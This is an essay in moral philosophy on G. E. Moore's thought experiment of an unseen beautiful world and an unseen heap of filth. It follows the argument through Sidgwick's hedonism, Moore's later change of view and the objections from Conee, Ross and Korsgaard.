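# Moore's beautiful world: can beauty that no one sees have intrinsic value?

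## What did Moore ask us to compare, and what was it meant to prove?

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958) argued that beauty is good in itself, even if nobody ever sees it. To support this, he asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being could ever visit, one as beautiful as possible and the other as foul, and to judge whether it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist. His claim about unseen beauty was one of the most contested in the book in the years after its publication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). Philosophers still disagree about whether anything can be good in a world where nobody experiences anything.

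Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. Most people would say that a friendship has intrinsic value, while a vaccination is worth having for what it prevents. Since good things in practice come with effects, it is hard to tell whether we are admiring the thing or its effects. Moore therefore asks us to imagine the thing existing quite alone and consider whether it would be good that it existed. He calls this the "method of absolute isolation" in *Chapter VI* of the book. This isolation test relies on a strict view, which Moore did not state explicitly until 1922, that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature and never on its relations to other things.

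### Sidgwick's restriction

Moore's opponent was Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), who had taught him when he was an undergraduate. Skelton shows in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019) that Moore learned a great deal from him. Sidgwick was a hedonist who held that pleasure alone is good as an end and pain alone is bad as an end, whoever feels them, including animals. On this view, everything else people prize is worth having only for the pleasure it brings or the pain it prevents.

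In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874; seventh edition 1907), Sidgwick reached hedonism by elimination. He begins in the ninth chapter of Book I, where he writes that, apart from the qualities of human beings, nothing seems good on reflection "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". No one, he thinks, would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings", even though people call landscapes good for being beautiful and bad for being ugly. He adds that those who call beauty objective usually mean that some standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists as beauty without any mind.

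Under Sidgwick's restriction, the only possible ultimate end for human beings besides happiness is the perfection or excellence of human existence. In Book III he narrows the options further. Virtuous conduct cannot be the ultimate good, he argues, since our ideas of virtue already presuppose some good that virtue promotes. Talents and graces are valuable for the conscious life they make possible, and bodily processes, taken merely as movements of matter, are neither good nor bad. That leaves desirable consciousness. Within consciousness, Sidgwick finds that knowing and willing are neutral once he separates them from the feelings that go with them. The only desirable quality he can find in a feeling, considered merely as a feeling, is its pleasantness.

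One could object that knowing a truth or contemplating real beauty is good because it connects a mind to something outside it. Sidgwick answers that, to him at least, such connections are not desirable in themselves, "any more than material or other objects are" apart from conscious existence. This answer relies on the restriction, since he treats it as settled that unexperienced objects are worthless and infers the disputed case from that. Moore complains in *Chapter III* of *Principia Ethica* that Sidgwick dismissed every end outside human existence in that one early passage and never considered them again. The complaint is slightly unfair, given Sidgwick's remarks about matter in Book III, though those remarks only repeat his verdict without adding an argument for it.

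### The two worlds

Sidgwick had said that no one would think it rational to produce beauty that could never be seen. Moore replies that he does think it rational. To persuade the reader, he asks us to imagine a world as beautiful as we can make it, containing whatever we most admire on earth (he suggests mountains, rivers, the sea, trees, sunsets, stars and the moon), in such exquisite proportion that no one thing jars against another. He then asks us to imagine the ugliest world we can, "simply one heap of filth", full of everything that most disgusts us and as far as possible "without one redeeming feature". The only thing we may not imagine is that any human being ever has lived, or ever could live, in either, so no one will enjoy the first or recoil from the second. Moore asks whether it is still irrational to hold that it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one.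 He cannot help thinking that it is better, and hopes that some readers will agree with him "in this extreme instance".

Sidgwick and Moore both allow for a beautiful world that no one can see. Sidgwick's remark about standards "valid for all minds" might suggest otherwise, but his sentence about producing natural beauty that no one could contemplate makes sense only if such beauty is possible. Later in the book, Moore defines the beautiful as something whose admiring contemplation is good in itself, and a valley can meet that description without anyone having stood in it.

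In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. It is better that the beautiful world should exist than that the heap of filth should, though no one will ever experience either.
2. The difference cannot lie in effects on anyone, since there is no one to affect. So it is a difference in intrinsic value.
3. If two things differ in intrinsic value, at least one of them has some. So something has intrinsic value out of relation to any consciousness.
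4. Sidgwick's restriction is incompatible with that. So the restriction is false.

Anyone who accepts step 1 must also reject hedonism. A hedonist judges a world's value by its surplus of pleasure over pain. Neither of these worlds contains any feeling, so the surplus is zero in both, and the hedonist must rank them equally however beautiful the first is and however ugly the second.

Hedonism entails that all value is restricted to conscious life, so refuting this restriction refutes hedonism. But someone can accept the restriction without being a hedonist, for example by holding that every good involves consciousness and counting knowledge or love among the goods. If Moore's argument works, it therefore refutes Sidgwick's theory along with every other account on which all value lies in conscious life, including the one Moore himself had come to accept by 1912.

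The argument requires only that the beautiful world be even slightly better than the ugly one. Moore admits that the beautiful world would be better with people there to enjoy it, and that their enjoyment might be worth far more than the scenery.

### "Better" does not mean "good"

Step 1 only compares the two worlds, so it does not establish whether either is good, bad or neutral. The beautiful world could be good and the ugly one neutral, or the beautiful world could be neutral and the ugly one bad. Schultz (2012), in *G. E. Moore*, takes Moore to believe that the beautiful world is good and the ugly one bad. That may well have been his opinion, but it does not follow from the comparison alone. To find out whether the beautiful world is good, we would have to compare it with there being no world at all, and Moore does not ask us to do that.

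This makes no difference to the argument against hedonism. If unseen filth is bad, then something other than pain is bad as an end, so hedonism is false, just as it would be if unseen beauty were good.

It makes a little difference to the case against Sidgwick's restriction. Sidgwick worded the restriction as a claim about goodness, so a defender could accept that the filth is bad and the beautiful world neutral, and still hold that nothing *good* exists apart from consciousness. But in a footnote that Moore left out when he copied the passage, Sidgwick considers people who look on the whole universe and find it "very good", as the Creator does in Genesis. He replies that ethics can make little use of their view. For practical purposes we have to think of some parts of the universe as less good than they might be, and we seem to have no ground for doing so among the parts that lack sentience,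 considered in themselves. This amounts to denying that anyone has grounds for ranking things that lack sentience, as Moore does with his two worlds. So even the weaker reading contradicts something Sidgwick held, and the footnote is a better target for Moore's argument than the sentence he quoted.

Moore overreaches when he infers, from the beautiful world being better than the ugly one, that its mere existence "adds something to the goodness of the whole" when people come to enjoy it. This does not follow, because the beautiful world could be better than the ugly one and still be worth nothing on its own. In that case, adding admirers might create a great deal of value, but all of it would belong to their enjoyment or to the combination of the world and their enjoyment. Moore's inference requires the premise that the beautiful world is good, and he has argued only that it is better than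 the ugly one.

### Whose absence?

Moore excludes only human beings from his two worlds. He puts trees and the sea in the beautiful world but doesn't mention birds or fish, and the ugly world might contain flies. If it does, a hedonist could count the flies' pleasure, perhaps in favour of the ugly world. Moore doesn't exclude God either, though Sidgwick discusses the divine existence in the passage that Moore quotes. A God who delighted in only one of the worlds would bring both back into relation with a consciousness, and Sidgwick could then attribute the whole difference in their value to God's delight.

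Moore had some excuse, because the sentence he focused on concerns contemplation "by human beings". But Sidgwick's restriction itself refers more widely to "some consciousness or feeling", as it had to, since his hedonism covers animals. Moore says he discovered that our ultimate end includes something "beyond the limits of human existence". Sidgwick never denied that in the sense that matters here, because his view already counts a dog's pleasure as part of that end.

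We can easily repair the example by removing every experiencer, human or not, from both worlds and allowing no spectator outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy already describes the beautiful world as having no minds in it, and the numbered steps above rely on the same version. The repaired case is harder to imagine than Moore's own, which matters for how far anyone should trust a judgement about it.

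### A better world and a duty to make one

Moore claims that it is better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we ought to produce it if the choice were ours. Supposing that "nothing better than beauty could then result from our efforts", he says, we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful. The second claim is the one that directly contradicts Sidgwick's remark about beauty, because that remark concerned rational aims. Someone who thinks that all reasons for action derive from somebody's interests could accept the first claim but deny that anyone has a reason to produce the beautiful world.

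Neither philosopher could easily take that way out. In *Principia Ethica* Moore defined duty in terms of good, so that saying one ought to do something just means that it will produce the most good possible. The duty to produce the better world then follows by definition. (Bertrand Russell soon persuaded him to drop the definition, but Moore still believed that we ought to produce the most good possible.) Sidgwick instead defined good in terms of rational desire. He held that ultimate good is what a rational being would desire and seek to realise if he had an equal concern for all existence. On this definition, anyone who judges the unseen beautiful world better is also judging that a rational and impartial being would prefer it. Readers who accept neither definition need a separate argument for the duty, which Moore doesn't give.

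Moore also calls the choice highly improbable, perhaps impossible. Any real decision could help or harm conscious beings, and he thinks some of these possible effects should always come before mere beauty. As things are, the pursuit of beauty for its own sake "must always be postponed". But his argument needs only one imaginable case in which unseen beauty would give somebody a reason to choose one course over another.

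### The version in the fellowship dissertations

The two worlds are older than *Principia Ethica*. Moore submitted two dissertations, both called "The Metaphysical Basis of Ethics", for a prize fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, unsuccessfully in 1897 and successfully in 1898. The 1897 dissertation ended with an eight-page appendix, "Professor Sidgwick's Hedonism", which was published in 2011. Moore began the appendix by conceding that his criticism directly concerned only a very small part of the *Methods*. He then identified the same short section of Book I as the first of two main steps in Sidgwick's argument for hedonism, and wrote that he could see no necessity in either step.

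The thought experiment already appears in Moore's unsuccessful 1897 dissertation. Perkins, in *The Early Moore and Russell*, a review of the printed dissertations, locates the "two worlds argument" on pages 88 and 89 of the volume, which fall inside the 1897 appendix. Moore very probably used the argument again in his 1898 dissertation. Perkins reports that the critique of Sidgwick's hedonism reappeared in an appendix to that dissertation, but the editors could find only the 1897 copy and printed no appendix for 1898.

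Sidgwick was one of the two examiners in 1897, so he was one of the first people to read the objection. Perkins writes that, in the interests of objectivity, he chose to say little about an appendix directed at himself, and he devoted his report to Moore's treatment of Kant. He thought the dissertation very promising, though its merit lay in "promise rather than performance". He seems to have borne no grudge. Schultz recounts that in 1898 he warned James Ward, his successor as examiner, not to spoil Moore's chances with faint praise.

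Sidgwick died in 1900, three years before Moore published the argument. He had been revising the *Methods* for a sixth edition, and its preface lists the ninth chapter of Book I among those where he made most of his changes. The preface does not date the revisions, so he may have made them before or after he read Moore. The chapter still contains the restriction and has no reply to Moore's example of the two worlds.

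## How much did Moore himself think unseen beauty was worth?

In 1903 Moore thought unseen beauty was worth very little, and by 1912 he thought it was worth nothing. His later view implies that his beautiful and ugly worlds are equal in value, but he rejected hedonism as firmly as before.

### From a little value to none

Moore gives unseen beauty a low value before he introduces the two worlds. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he writes that consciousness of a beautiful object has great intrinsic value, but that the object itself has "comparatively little value" if no one is conscious of it. He adds that people commonly think it has none. Two chapters later, in *Hedonism*, he compares the two worlds and concludes that the existence of beauty adds something to the goodness of any whole containing it, but he doesn't claim that it adds much.

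Moore gives some idea of the amount in the sixth chapter, *The Ideal*. He thinks the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know. He repeats that the mere existence of beauty seems to have some value, but concedes to Sidgwick that this value is "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of beauty. Later in the chapter he describes material objects as having "little or no intrinsic value", adding "as has been said", although until then he had allowed beautiful ones a small value. He then argues that the best possible world would have to include material qualities even if they were "perfectly worthless in themselves".

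If beautiful objects have no value, the beautiful world is worth nothing by itself and adds no value of its own when people enjoy it. It could still be better than the ugly world, because unseen filth might be bad. *Principia Ethica* allows for this. Moore holds in *The Ideal* that a pain no one was conscious of would not be an evil, but he doesn't extend the point to ugliness.

Moore is also inconsistent about duty. In his reply to Sidgwick, he says we would have a positive duty to create unseen beauty if we could achieve nothing better. But in the later passage about negligible value, he writes that only affection and the enjoyment of beauty can justify performing any duty. Perhaps he meant the later remark to cover only the choices people really face.

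Moore clearly breaks with his earlier view in *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912). There he says it seems that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He says that every good also seems to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of parts. The beautiful world is easily complex enough, but it fails the first condition because it contains no consciousness. Moore adds that nothing seems to be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling.

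Together these remarks imply that the two worlds are equal in value if neither contains anyone to experience it. The beautiful world cannot be good and the filthy one cannot be bad, so both are worth zero. This result depends on the remark about badness, because without it the filthy world could still be worse than nothing.

The 1912 chapter also compares a thing with nothing at all, which the argument about the two worlds does not do. Moore says we ought to prefer any action whose only effect is an intrinsic good to an action with no effects. The beautiful world no longer passes this test. Skelton explains that when two actions tie for the best result, Moore regards both as right and neither as a duty. So someone who had to create one of the two worlds could choose the heap of filth and do nothing wrong.

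Moore is tentative about all this and gives no argument for it. He makes the claim about feeling in one of two final remarks for which he says he has just enough space. He doesn't mention the two worlds there, and his note on further reading recommends *Principia Ethica* as presenting "the same general view in a rather different form", although in that book he argues at length for what he has just denied.

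### Organic unities

Moore could give up the value of unseen beauty without changing much else, because most of the value he cared about lay in organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values their parts would have alone. Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities* that Moore's first example was consciousness of beauty. A beautiful object that no one observes is worth little, and so is bare consciousness, but being conscious of the beautiful object is worth a great deal.

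Suppose, using invented numbers, that admiring contemplation of a landscape is worth 10, whether or not the landscape is real, and that the existence of a beautiful landscape is worth 1. Suppose also that when someone contemplates a real landscape and rightly believes it is real, the combination has a further value of 50. Moore calls this further value the value of the whole "as a whole". He adds it to the values of the parts to get the value "on the whole", which here is 10 + 1 + 50 = 61.

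| Case | Contemplation | Existing beauty | Value as a whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real landscape that no one sees | none | 1 | none | 1 |
| A landscape that someone merely imagines | 10 | none | none | 10 |
| A real landscape that someone contemplates, believing it real | 10 | 1 | 50 | 61 |
| The same, if existing beauty is worth nothing | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |

Moore makes the third number large because of a thought experiment about illusion, also in *The Ideal*. He imagines a person who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and enjoying the company of admirable people, none of it real. He judges this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the people exist just as the person believes. Part of the difference is that the second universe contains more good things, especially the people. But Moore thinks the value of beautiful inanimate objects is far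 too small to explain how much better it is to appreciate a real landscape than an imaginary one. In the table, appreciating the real landscape is worth 51 more, and the landscape's own value accounts for only 1 of that. The rest comes from combining the contemplation with a real object and a true belief in it.

If existing beauty is worth nothing, the total falls from 61 to 60. Reflecting on the experience of looking at real landscapes could not settle which figure is right, since a slightly larger value for the combination would explain the same judgements. Moore tried to consider the value of existing beauty by itself only when he compared the two worlds. After he stopped trusting his verdict on them, nothing else in his theory required existing beauty to be worth anything.

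### Why a part keeps its value

We could also get the same total of 61 by saying that the landscape itself rises in value from 1 to 51 when someone sees it. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, distinguishes these two ways of understanding organic unities. In his example, two states worth 5 each combine to make a whole worth 15. We can say that each state is still worth 5 and the whole has an additional 5 of its own, or that one of the states has risen from 5 to 10.

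Moore accepts only the first description. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he writes that a part of a valuable whole has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. Inferring that a part is good because the whole is good would be like inferring that each of two stones is two because together they are two. Moore holds that a thing people call valuable merely "as a part" has no value itself but belongs to something that does. He applies this even to a living arm, which might seem to have great value as part of a body but none alone.

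This follows from his strict view that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own nature. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) explains that, on this view, a thing must have the same intrinsic value in all circumstances, and anything exactly like it must have that value too. Being seen is a relation between a landscape and a spectator. If the spectator's arrival doesn't change the landscape itself, it can't change the landscape's intrinsic value.

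Moore thinks a part keeps its value whatever surrounds it. He relied on this in the last step of his argument against Sidgwick, where he concluded that beauty adds something to the goodness of a world full of admirers, though he had considered the beautiful world only without them. On his view, a landscape worth 1 in the empty world is still worth 1 in the inhabited one. If its value could fall to nothing once people were enjoying it, we could learn little from the isolation test about the world we live in.

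Even if existing beauty always adds its own value to the sum, a world could still be better without it. A combination can have negative value as a whole, and Moore accepts in *The Ideal* that a whole containing every good thing might be worse than one with some of them missing.

A proposal Heathwood describes for avoiding organic unities altogether offers another way to block the step. On this proposal, a simple state such as being pleased lacks enough detail to have value, and only a fuller state, such as being pleased by a particular fact, has any. Applied to landscapes, this would mean that "a beautiful valley exists" has no value until we specify whether anyone sees it. The existence of an unseen valley could then be slightly good without adding anything to the value of a valley that someone enjoys.

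### Could enough unseen worlds outweigh one spectator?

Moore's premises from 1903 seem to imply that enough unseen beauty could be worth more than somebody's enjoyment of beauty, although he doesn't raise the question. Even if one unseen world has negligible value beside that enjoyment, the values of many such worlds add up. On the numbers above, 62 unseen worlds would be worth more than one world with a single admiring spectator. If each unseen world were worth a millionth instead of 1, it would take a little over sixty million. Each additional world would be worth as much as the first, because things that are exactly alike have exactly the same intrinsic value. Since Moore thought that we ought always to produce the most good possible, someone who had to choose would apparently have a duty to create the unseen worlds instead of the one with a spectator.

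Moore's rule that beauty must wait for any greater good doesn't help here, because the unseen worlds taken together would be the greater good.

Moore could appeal to organic unities, since the value of a collection need not equal the sum of the values of its members. But each world would keep its own small value, so to keep the total small, the collection would need a negative value as a whole that grew as fast as the number of worlds. It is hard to see where that negative value would come from. Some philosophers think a varied life is better than a monotonous one even when the individual days are equally good, and one might think less of sixty million copies of the same valley for the same reason. But we could avoid this objection by making the valleys different.

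Moore could also claim that no amount of unseen beauty is worth as much as even one person's enjoyment of beauty. His remark that only affection and enjoyment can justify a duty suggests this view. But he described the difference as one of size, and a small amount repeated often enough exceeds any fixed larger amount, so he would need a further principle to defend the claim. The problem doesn't arise on his 1912 view, because worlds without consciousness are worth nothing, however many there are. That is a reason to prefer the later view, though Moore doesn't give it.

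### Rejecting hedonism without the beautiful world

Moore already had a second argument against hedonism in 1903, which allowed him to grant that unseen beauty is worthless. Sidgwick had argued that knowledge and the contemplation of beauty are not desirable apart from the feelings that accompany them, and concluded that only pleasant feeling is good. In *Hedonism* Moore replies that this does not follow, because even if contemplating beauty without enjoyment is worth nothing, the value of enjoying beauty may belong to the whole experience rather than to the pleasure alone.

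For example, suppose that of the 10 we gave to contemplation, awareness of the landscape's beautiful qualities would be worth 0 by itself, the pleasure would be worth 1 by itself, and combining them adds another 9. Sidgwick would then be right that the awareness is worthless alone but wrong to credit the pleasure with the full 10. Moore makes a similar point about listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The appropriate emotion would be worth little if the listener heard no notes, and hearing every note would be worth little to someone who could not make out the melodies and harmonies.

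In *Intrinsic Value* Moore sets the argument out more formally. Let A be the pleasure in some good whole and B everything else in it, and suppose that B alone is not good. Moore challenges the seemingly obvious inference that adding B to A cannot produce anything better than A. This inference depends on the assumption that the value of the whole exceeds the value of A by exactly the value B would have alone. He denies that this assumption is a law of arithmetic or self-evident. We can use arithmetic to add the values of A and B, but not to determine whether the value of the whole is their sum.

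This shows only that Sidgwick's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, and hedonism could still be true. To show that it is false, Moore applies the isolation test to pleasure. He complains that Sidgwick applied it only to the other parts of a good experience. Suppose we were conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even that we were conscious. Moore thinks no one could find this very desirable, however great the pleasure. In 1912 he compares a drunkard who takes intense pleasure in smashing crockery with a person who fully appreciates *King Lear*. A hedonist has to say that their states of mind have equal intrinsic value if they contain equal pleasure.

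Moore recognises that Sidgwick could reply that we rank such experiences by their consequences, and he admits that neither side can prove its case. But these judgements are about conscious lives, so someone can accept them and still agree with Sidgwick that nothing is good apart from consciousness. Moore later took that position himself. He even thought that every good thing might have to include some pleasure, but he remained certain that the amount of pleasure does not determine how good the whole is.

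### Can a thing be beautiful if no one sees it?

Moore still believed that things could be beautiful unseen after he stopped believing that it was good for them to exist unseen. The two beliefs are separate because he defined the beautiful in *The Ideal* as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself".

Moore's explanation of this definition makes it hard to call an unseen world beautiful. He says that to call something beautiful is to say that it is a necessary element in something good. Taken literally, this means an unseen valley can't be beautiful, since it is not an element in anybody's contemplation. Moore must mean that admiring contemplation of the valley *would* be good. On this reading, his stipulation that no one could ever visit the valley doesn't matter, because someone elsewhere could contemplate scenery exactly like it, or imagine the valley, as Moore asks his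 readers to do.

The definition also fits what Moore later wrote in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, where he compares "beautiful" with "yellow". Anything exactly like a yellow patch would be yellow too, even in a universe with different laws of nature, and he thinks the same is true of beauty. A thing's power to please spectators is different, since the same valley might please no one under other laws. But on Moore's definition, calling the valley beautiful means that admiring it would be good, whether or not anyone would admire it. The valley would therefore still be beautiful in a universe where it pleased no one, and the people there would be missing something.

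In this essay Moore calls beauty an intrinsic kind of value, but he distinguishes the beautiful, which belongs to aesthetics, from the good, which belongs to ethics. He can therefore hold that a valley is beautiful because of its own nature without holding that its existence makes the universe any better, so he is not necessarily returning to his view of 1903.

Moore's definition of beauty gives us no reason to think that a thing's beauty makes its existence good. He says that to call a thing beautiful is not to say that it is good. He defines "ugly" in the same way, as that which it is evil to contemplate with admiration, so the ugliness of the filth does not make its existence bad either. We could therefore know that one world was beautiful and the other ugly without knowing that the first was better. The definition does give us a reason to bring spectators to the valley. Similarly, if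 a novel would be worth reading, that is a reason to read it, but not obviously a reason to print a copy and seal it in a vault forever.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that defining "beautiful" as "good to contemplate admiringly" makes the claim that it is good to contemplate beauty almost a tautology. Moore had made the same kind of objection to defining "good" as "pleasant". He thought that probably no one had ever doubted that appreciating beauty is good, but he also treated the great value of that appreciation as part of the fundamental truth of moral philosophy, which a near-tautology could hardly be. If he gave up the definition to protect that claim, he would still have to judge separately whether unseen beauty was good.

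Moore's view of the nature of beauty was closer to that of his old teacher, Sidgwick, than their quarrel suggests. Sidgwick's standard "valid for all minds" and Moore's definition both explain beauty by reference to minds, but neither makes a thing beautiful just because it pleases somebody. Moore adds that the standard is correct because admiring the right things is good. Both can call an unseen valley beautiful in the sense that it meets the standard. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick also allowed that an artist might devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who would see them, so long as they were possible objects of contemplation. By 1912 Moore could have agreed with Sidgwick that a painting in a locked room may be worth making if somebody might one day look at it, but that its existence is worth nothing if nobody ever can.

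## Can we trust our judgement about worlds that no one sees?

Moore's argument against Sidgwick depends on a single judgement, that the unseen beautiful world is better than the unseen heap of filth. He gave no argument for this judgement, and nobody can check it by observing the worlds. We therefore have to ask what leads people to make it, and whether they would make it even if it were false.

### Conee's funny story

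Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, suspects that we mistake our own pleasure for a perception of value. He first replaces the heap of filth with a neutral world, because hedonists can hold that ugliness is bad in various ways. This is open to hedonists who hold only the view he is defending at this point, that only pleasure is good, but not to Sidgwick, who also holds that only pain is bad. The change also lets us ask whether the beautiful world is good, not merely better than filth, and avoids the disgust that the filth provokes.

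Even when we compare the beautiful world with a neutral one instead of a filthy one, we can judge it only by imagining it, and it is the more pleasant of the two to imagine. Moore specified that no one sees the beautiful world, but readers still see it, in a sense, when they imagine it. He asked them to fill it with whatever they most admire, so each reader imagines a world that suits their own taste. Conee thinks we easily underestimate how much this pleasure can distract us from judging what the world is worth.

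As a parallel, Conee imagines a world without conscious life in which randomly moving atoms happen to reproduce exactly the look and sound of someone telling the funniest anecdote you have heard lately. Nothing else exists there. He compares this world with an empty void. We can hardly help liking the world with the anecdote better, and we are tempted to call it a better place, but Conee says that on sober reflection we can decline to draw that conclusion. We realise that thinking about this world amuses us and that it contains something with a strong tendency to cause enjoyment, but that it has no value beyond that. He believes we can realise the same about the beautiful world, and that anyone who still sides with Moore needs to give a further argument.

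The two cases differ in at least one important way. An anecdote is funny partly because somebody means something by it. Atoms that happen to make the right noises are not telling an anecdote, so we may be unimpressed because nothing funny is there, rather than because unheard funniness is worthless. In Moore's world, by contrast, the mountains really exist. But we can remove this difference by imagining a world that contains only a lake of delicious soup. The soup is real, and it is nicer to think about than a void, yet it is hard to believe that it makes the universe any better.

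Moore could answer that "beautiful", unlike "delicious" and "funny", does not describe only a power to please people. But by his own definition, a thing can be beautiful without its existence being good, so he would still need the disputed judgement about the unseen world.

A better reply is that if the pleasure of imagining something were enough to make us judge it good, we would judge the funny world good too, and on reflection we don't. So someone who reflects just as soberly on the beautiful world and still finds it better than a neutral one has some reason to think that pleasure doesn't fully explain their judgement. Conee predicts that such people will change their minds, but some may not.

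Besides pleasure, the things we usually associate with a scene could mislead us. In the same chapter Conee discusses an objection to hedonism from the philosopher C. D. Broad, who thought it obvious that malice, meaning pleasure in someone's undeserved misfortune, is bad in itself and worse the more pleasant it is. Conee replies that it is hard, and perhaps psychologically impossible, to evaluate malice for long without thinking of the circumstances that usually surround it, such as the despair of the malicious person. He does not extend the point to Moore's worlds, but it fits them well. Green valleys usually have clean water and healthy animals, and heaps of filth usually spread disease. Anyone who tries to imagine a valley without even an insect in it will probably end up imagining some of its usual inhabitants.

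### Explaining a judgement without refuting it

Explaining why a judgement attracts us doesn't show that it is false. Someone might believe that the earth is round only because a teacher frightened them into it, but the earth would still be round. Conee accepts this. The only way he knows to refute an appeal to intuition outright is to derive a contradiction from it, and he cannot do that here. Instead, he looks for a truth that people may be mistaking for the claim they find intuitive. For example, a person standing still on solid ground may seem to know that they are not moving, when they know only that they are not moving relative to the ground.

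Moore's only evidence for his judgement is that it seems true. If it would seem true to us whether or not it was true, he has no evidence for it.

But feelings do not always mislead. Thinking about a kind act is pleasant, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that kindness is good. Conee himself suggests, when discussing malice, that displeasure under the right conditions may be evidence that something is bad. A follower of Moore can ask why the pleasure of imagining the beautiful world isn't evidence that it is good.

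The hedonist's best answer is that both sides can already explain why we feel we are in the presence of something valuable when we imagine the beautiful world. Moore and Sidgwick agree that enjoying the contemplation of beauty is good, though they disagree about why. Imagining the beautiful world is close to doing that, so we can explain the feeling without supposing that the world's existence is good as well. This is a reason to doubt Moore's judgement, but not to conclude that the world is worthless.

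The judgement that unseen beauty has no value may also be distorted. We care mostly about how people and animals fare, so a world without them may not interest us. In 1903 Moore thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of enjoying it, and we could easily overlook a value that small.

### The first readers, and Ross

Russell suggested a different distortion when explaining why hedonists are so difficult to persuade. In his *Review of G.E. Moore, Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that the habit of defending a system quickly damages a person's ability to see facts, and that trained philosophers would therefore find the book harder than unbiased readers would. Yet Russell, who had no hedonist system to protect and thought Moore had begun a revolution in ethics, did not defend the value of unseen beauty. He does not mention the two worlds, and he begins his own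 example of an organic unity by remarking that a beautiful object unseen "has little or no value".

Other early reviewers were less impressed by the book's originality. Hurka reports that they admired the clarity of Moore's criticisms of John Stuart Mill and others but found most of them familiar, and that Bernard Bosanquet, writing in *Mind*, saw Sidgwick's influence throughout. E. E. Constance Jones, a former student of Sidgwick who defended his hedonism, also compared the two men in "Mr. Moore on Hedonism" (1906). According to Hurka, she said that Moore was merely repeating Sidgwick's view when he insisted that we know ultimate goods by intuition. If she was right, Moore had no new method for settling the dispute and could only appeal to his own intuition against that of Sidgwick, his teacher.

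W. D. Ross had the contrary intuition. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that if we imagine a universe with no mind in it, we will find nothing there that we can call good in itself. He allowed that many good things could not exist without a material world, since much of our knowledge and aesthetic enjoyment is of material things. But he thought material things themselves were valuable only as means.

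Ross is a difficult opponent for Moore because he was not a hedonist. He counted virtue and knowledge as good in themselves, and Hurka notes that Ross also adopted the isolation test and Moore's strict view of intrinsic value. Ross claims only that unseen beauty cannot be good, so the beautiful world could still be better than the filthy one.

According to Hurka, Moore was more confident than his predecessors that people would agree once someone had framed the question properly, so he tended to blame any remaining disagreement on conceptual confusion. He thought hedonists had confused goodness with some natural property such as being pleasant. This explanation does not work for Ross, who largely shared Moore's view that goodness is a simple, indefinable property, or for Moore himself, who had come round to something like Ross's verdict by 1912.

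It doesn't obviously work for hedonists either. In a 1901 exchange, two years before *Principia Ethica*, Jones agreed that the basic concept of ethics is indefinable but denied that this favours any particular view about which things are good. A hedonist can share Moore's concept of goodness and still believe that only pleasure is good.

Describing the worlds in more detail would not settle whether the beautiful one is good. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore argues that a list of all a thing's intrinsic properties would describe it completely without mentioning its value. Moore and Ross could therefore agree about every tree and sunset in the beautiful world and still disagree about its value.

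When Moore called a proposition an intuition, he meant only that it could not be proved, and he accepted that a proposition could seem self-evident and still be false. Sidgwick had set conditions for trusting such propositions. They should be clear, consistent with one another and supported by a broad consensus. Hurka argues that Moore implicitly accepted these conditions, and takes his efforts to explain away disagreement as a sign that he accepted the one about consensus. Moore's judgement about unseen beauty does not meet that condition, since careful people who understand the question reject it.

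But Sidgwick's restriction is in doubt too. He had said that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty apart from any possible contemplation of it, yet Moore, after thinking hard about it, did. Because they disagree, Moore cannot be sure of the premise he used to refute the restriction, nor Sidgwick of the restriction he used to reach hedonism.

### Does isolation remove what it is meant to measure?

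So far we have assumed that we can see a thing's value by imagining it existing alone. That assumption rests on Moore's strict view of intrinsic value.

In the 1922 essay, Moore distinguishes being intrinsic in this strict sense from being objective. Suppose that "better" meant "favoured by the struggle for existence". Whether one type of human being was better than another would then be an objective matter, whatever anyone felt about it. But it would not depend only on the two types, since the other type might have won in a different climate or under different laws of nature. Moore thinks that people who insist that goodness is objective usually also want a thing's goodness to stay the same when its surroundings change.

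On the strict view, exactly similar things *must* have the same intrinsic value. Moore intends this to be stronger than the claim that no two exactly similar things happen to differ in value, which would be true if every valuable thing were unique. He also intends it to be stronger than the claim that the laws of nature prevent them from differing, because he thinks it would hold under any laws. He cannot see how to derive it from logic either, and he admits that he does not know what this "must" means.

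If goodness is intrinsic in this sense, the isolation test is sound in principle, because imagining a valley without its surroundings cannot change the valley's value. But we cannot conclude from a definition of intrinsic value that everything worth having for its own sake is valuable in that way.

In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Korsgaard argues that philosophers have treated two distinctions as one. The first is between ends, which we value for their own sake, and means, which we value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Langton (2007) explains that the first concerns how we value things, while the second concerns how things have value. Moore assumed that anything good as an end must be good because of its own nature alone. On Korsgaard's account, something can be valuable as an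 end because of its relations to other things.

In *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, Fletcher (2008) discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Many people would think the pen worth keeping for its own sake because of its history, even if nobody ever writes with it again. To apply the isolation test, we imagine a universe containing nothing but the pen, with no Lincoln and no proclamation. We would then judge the pen worthless, because the test has removed the history that made it valuable.

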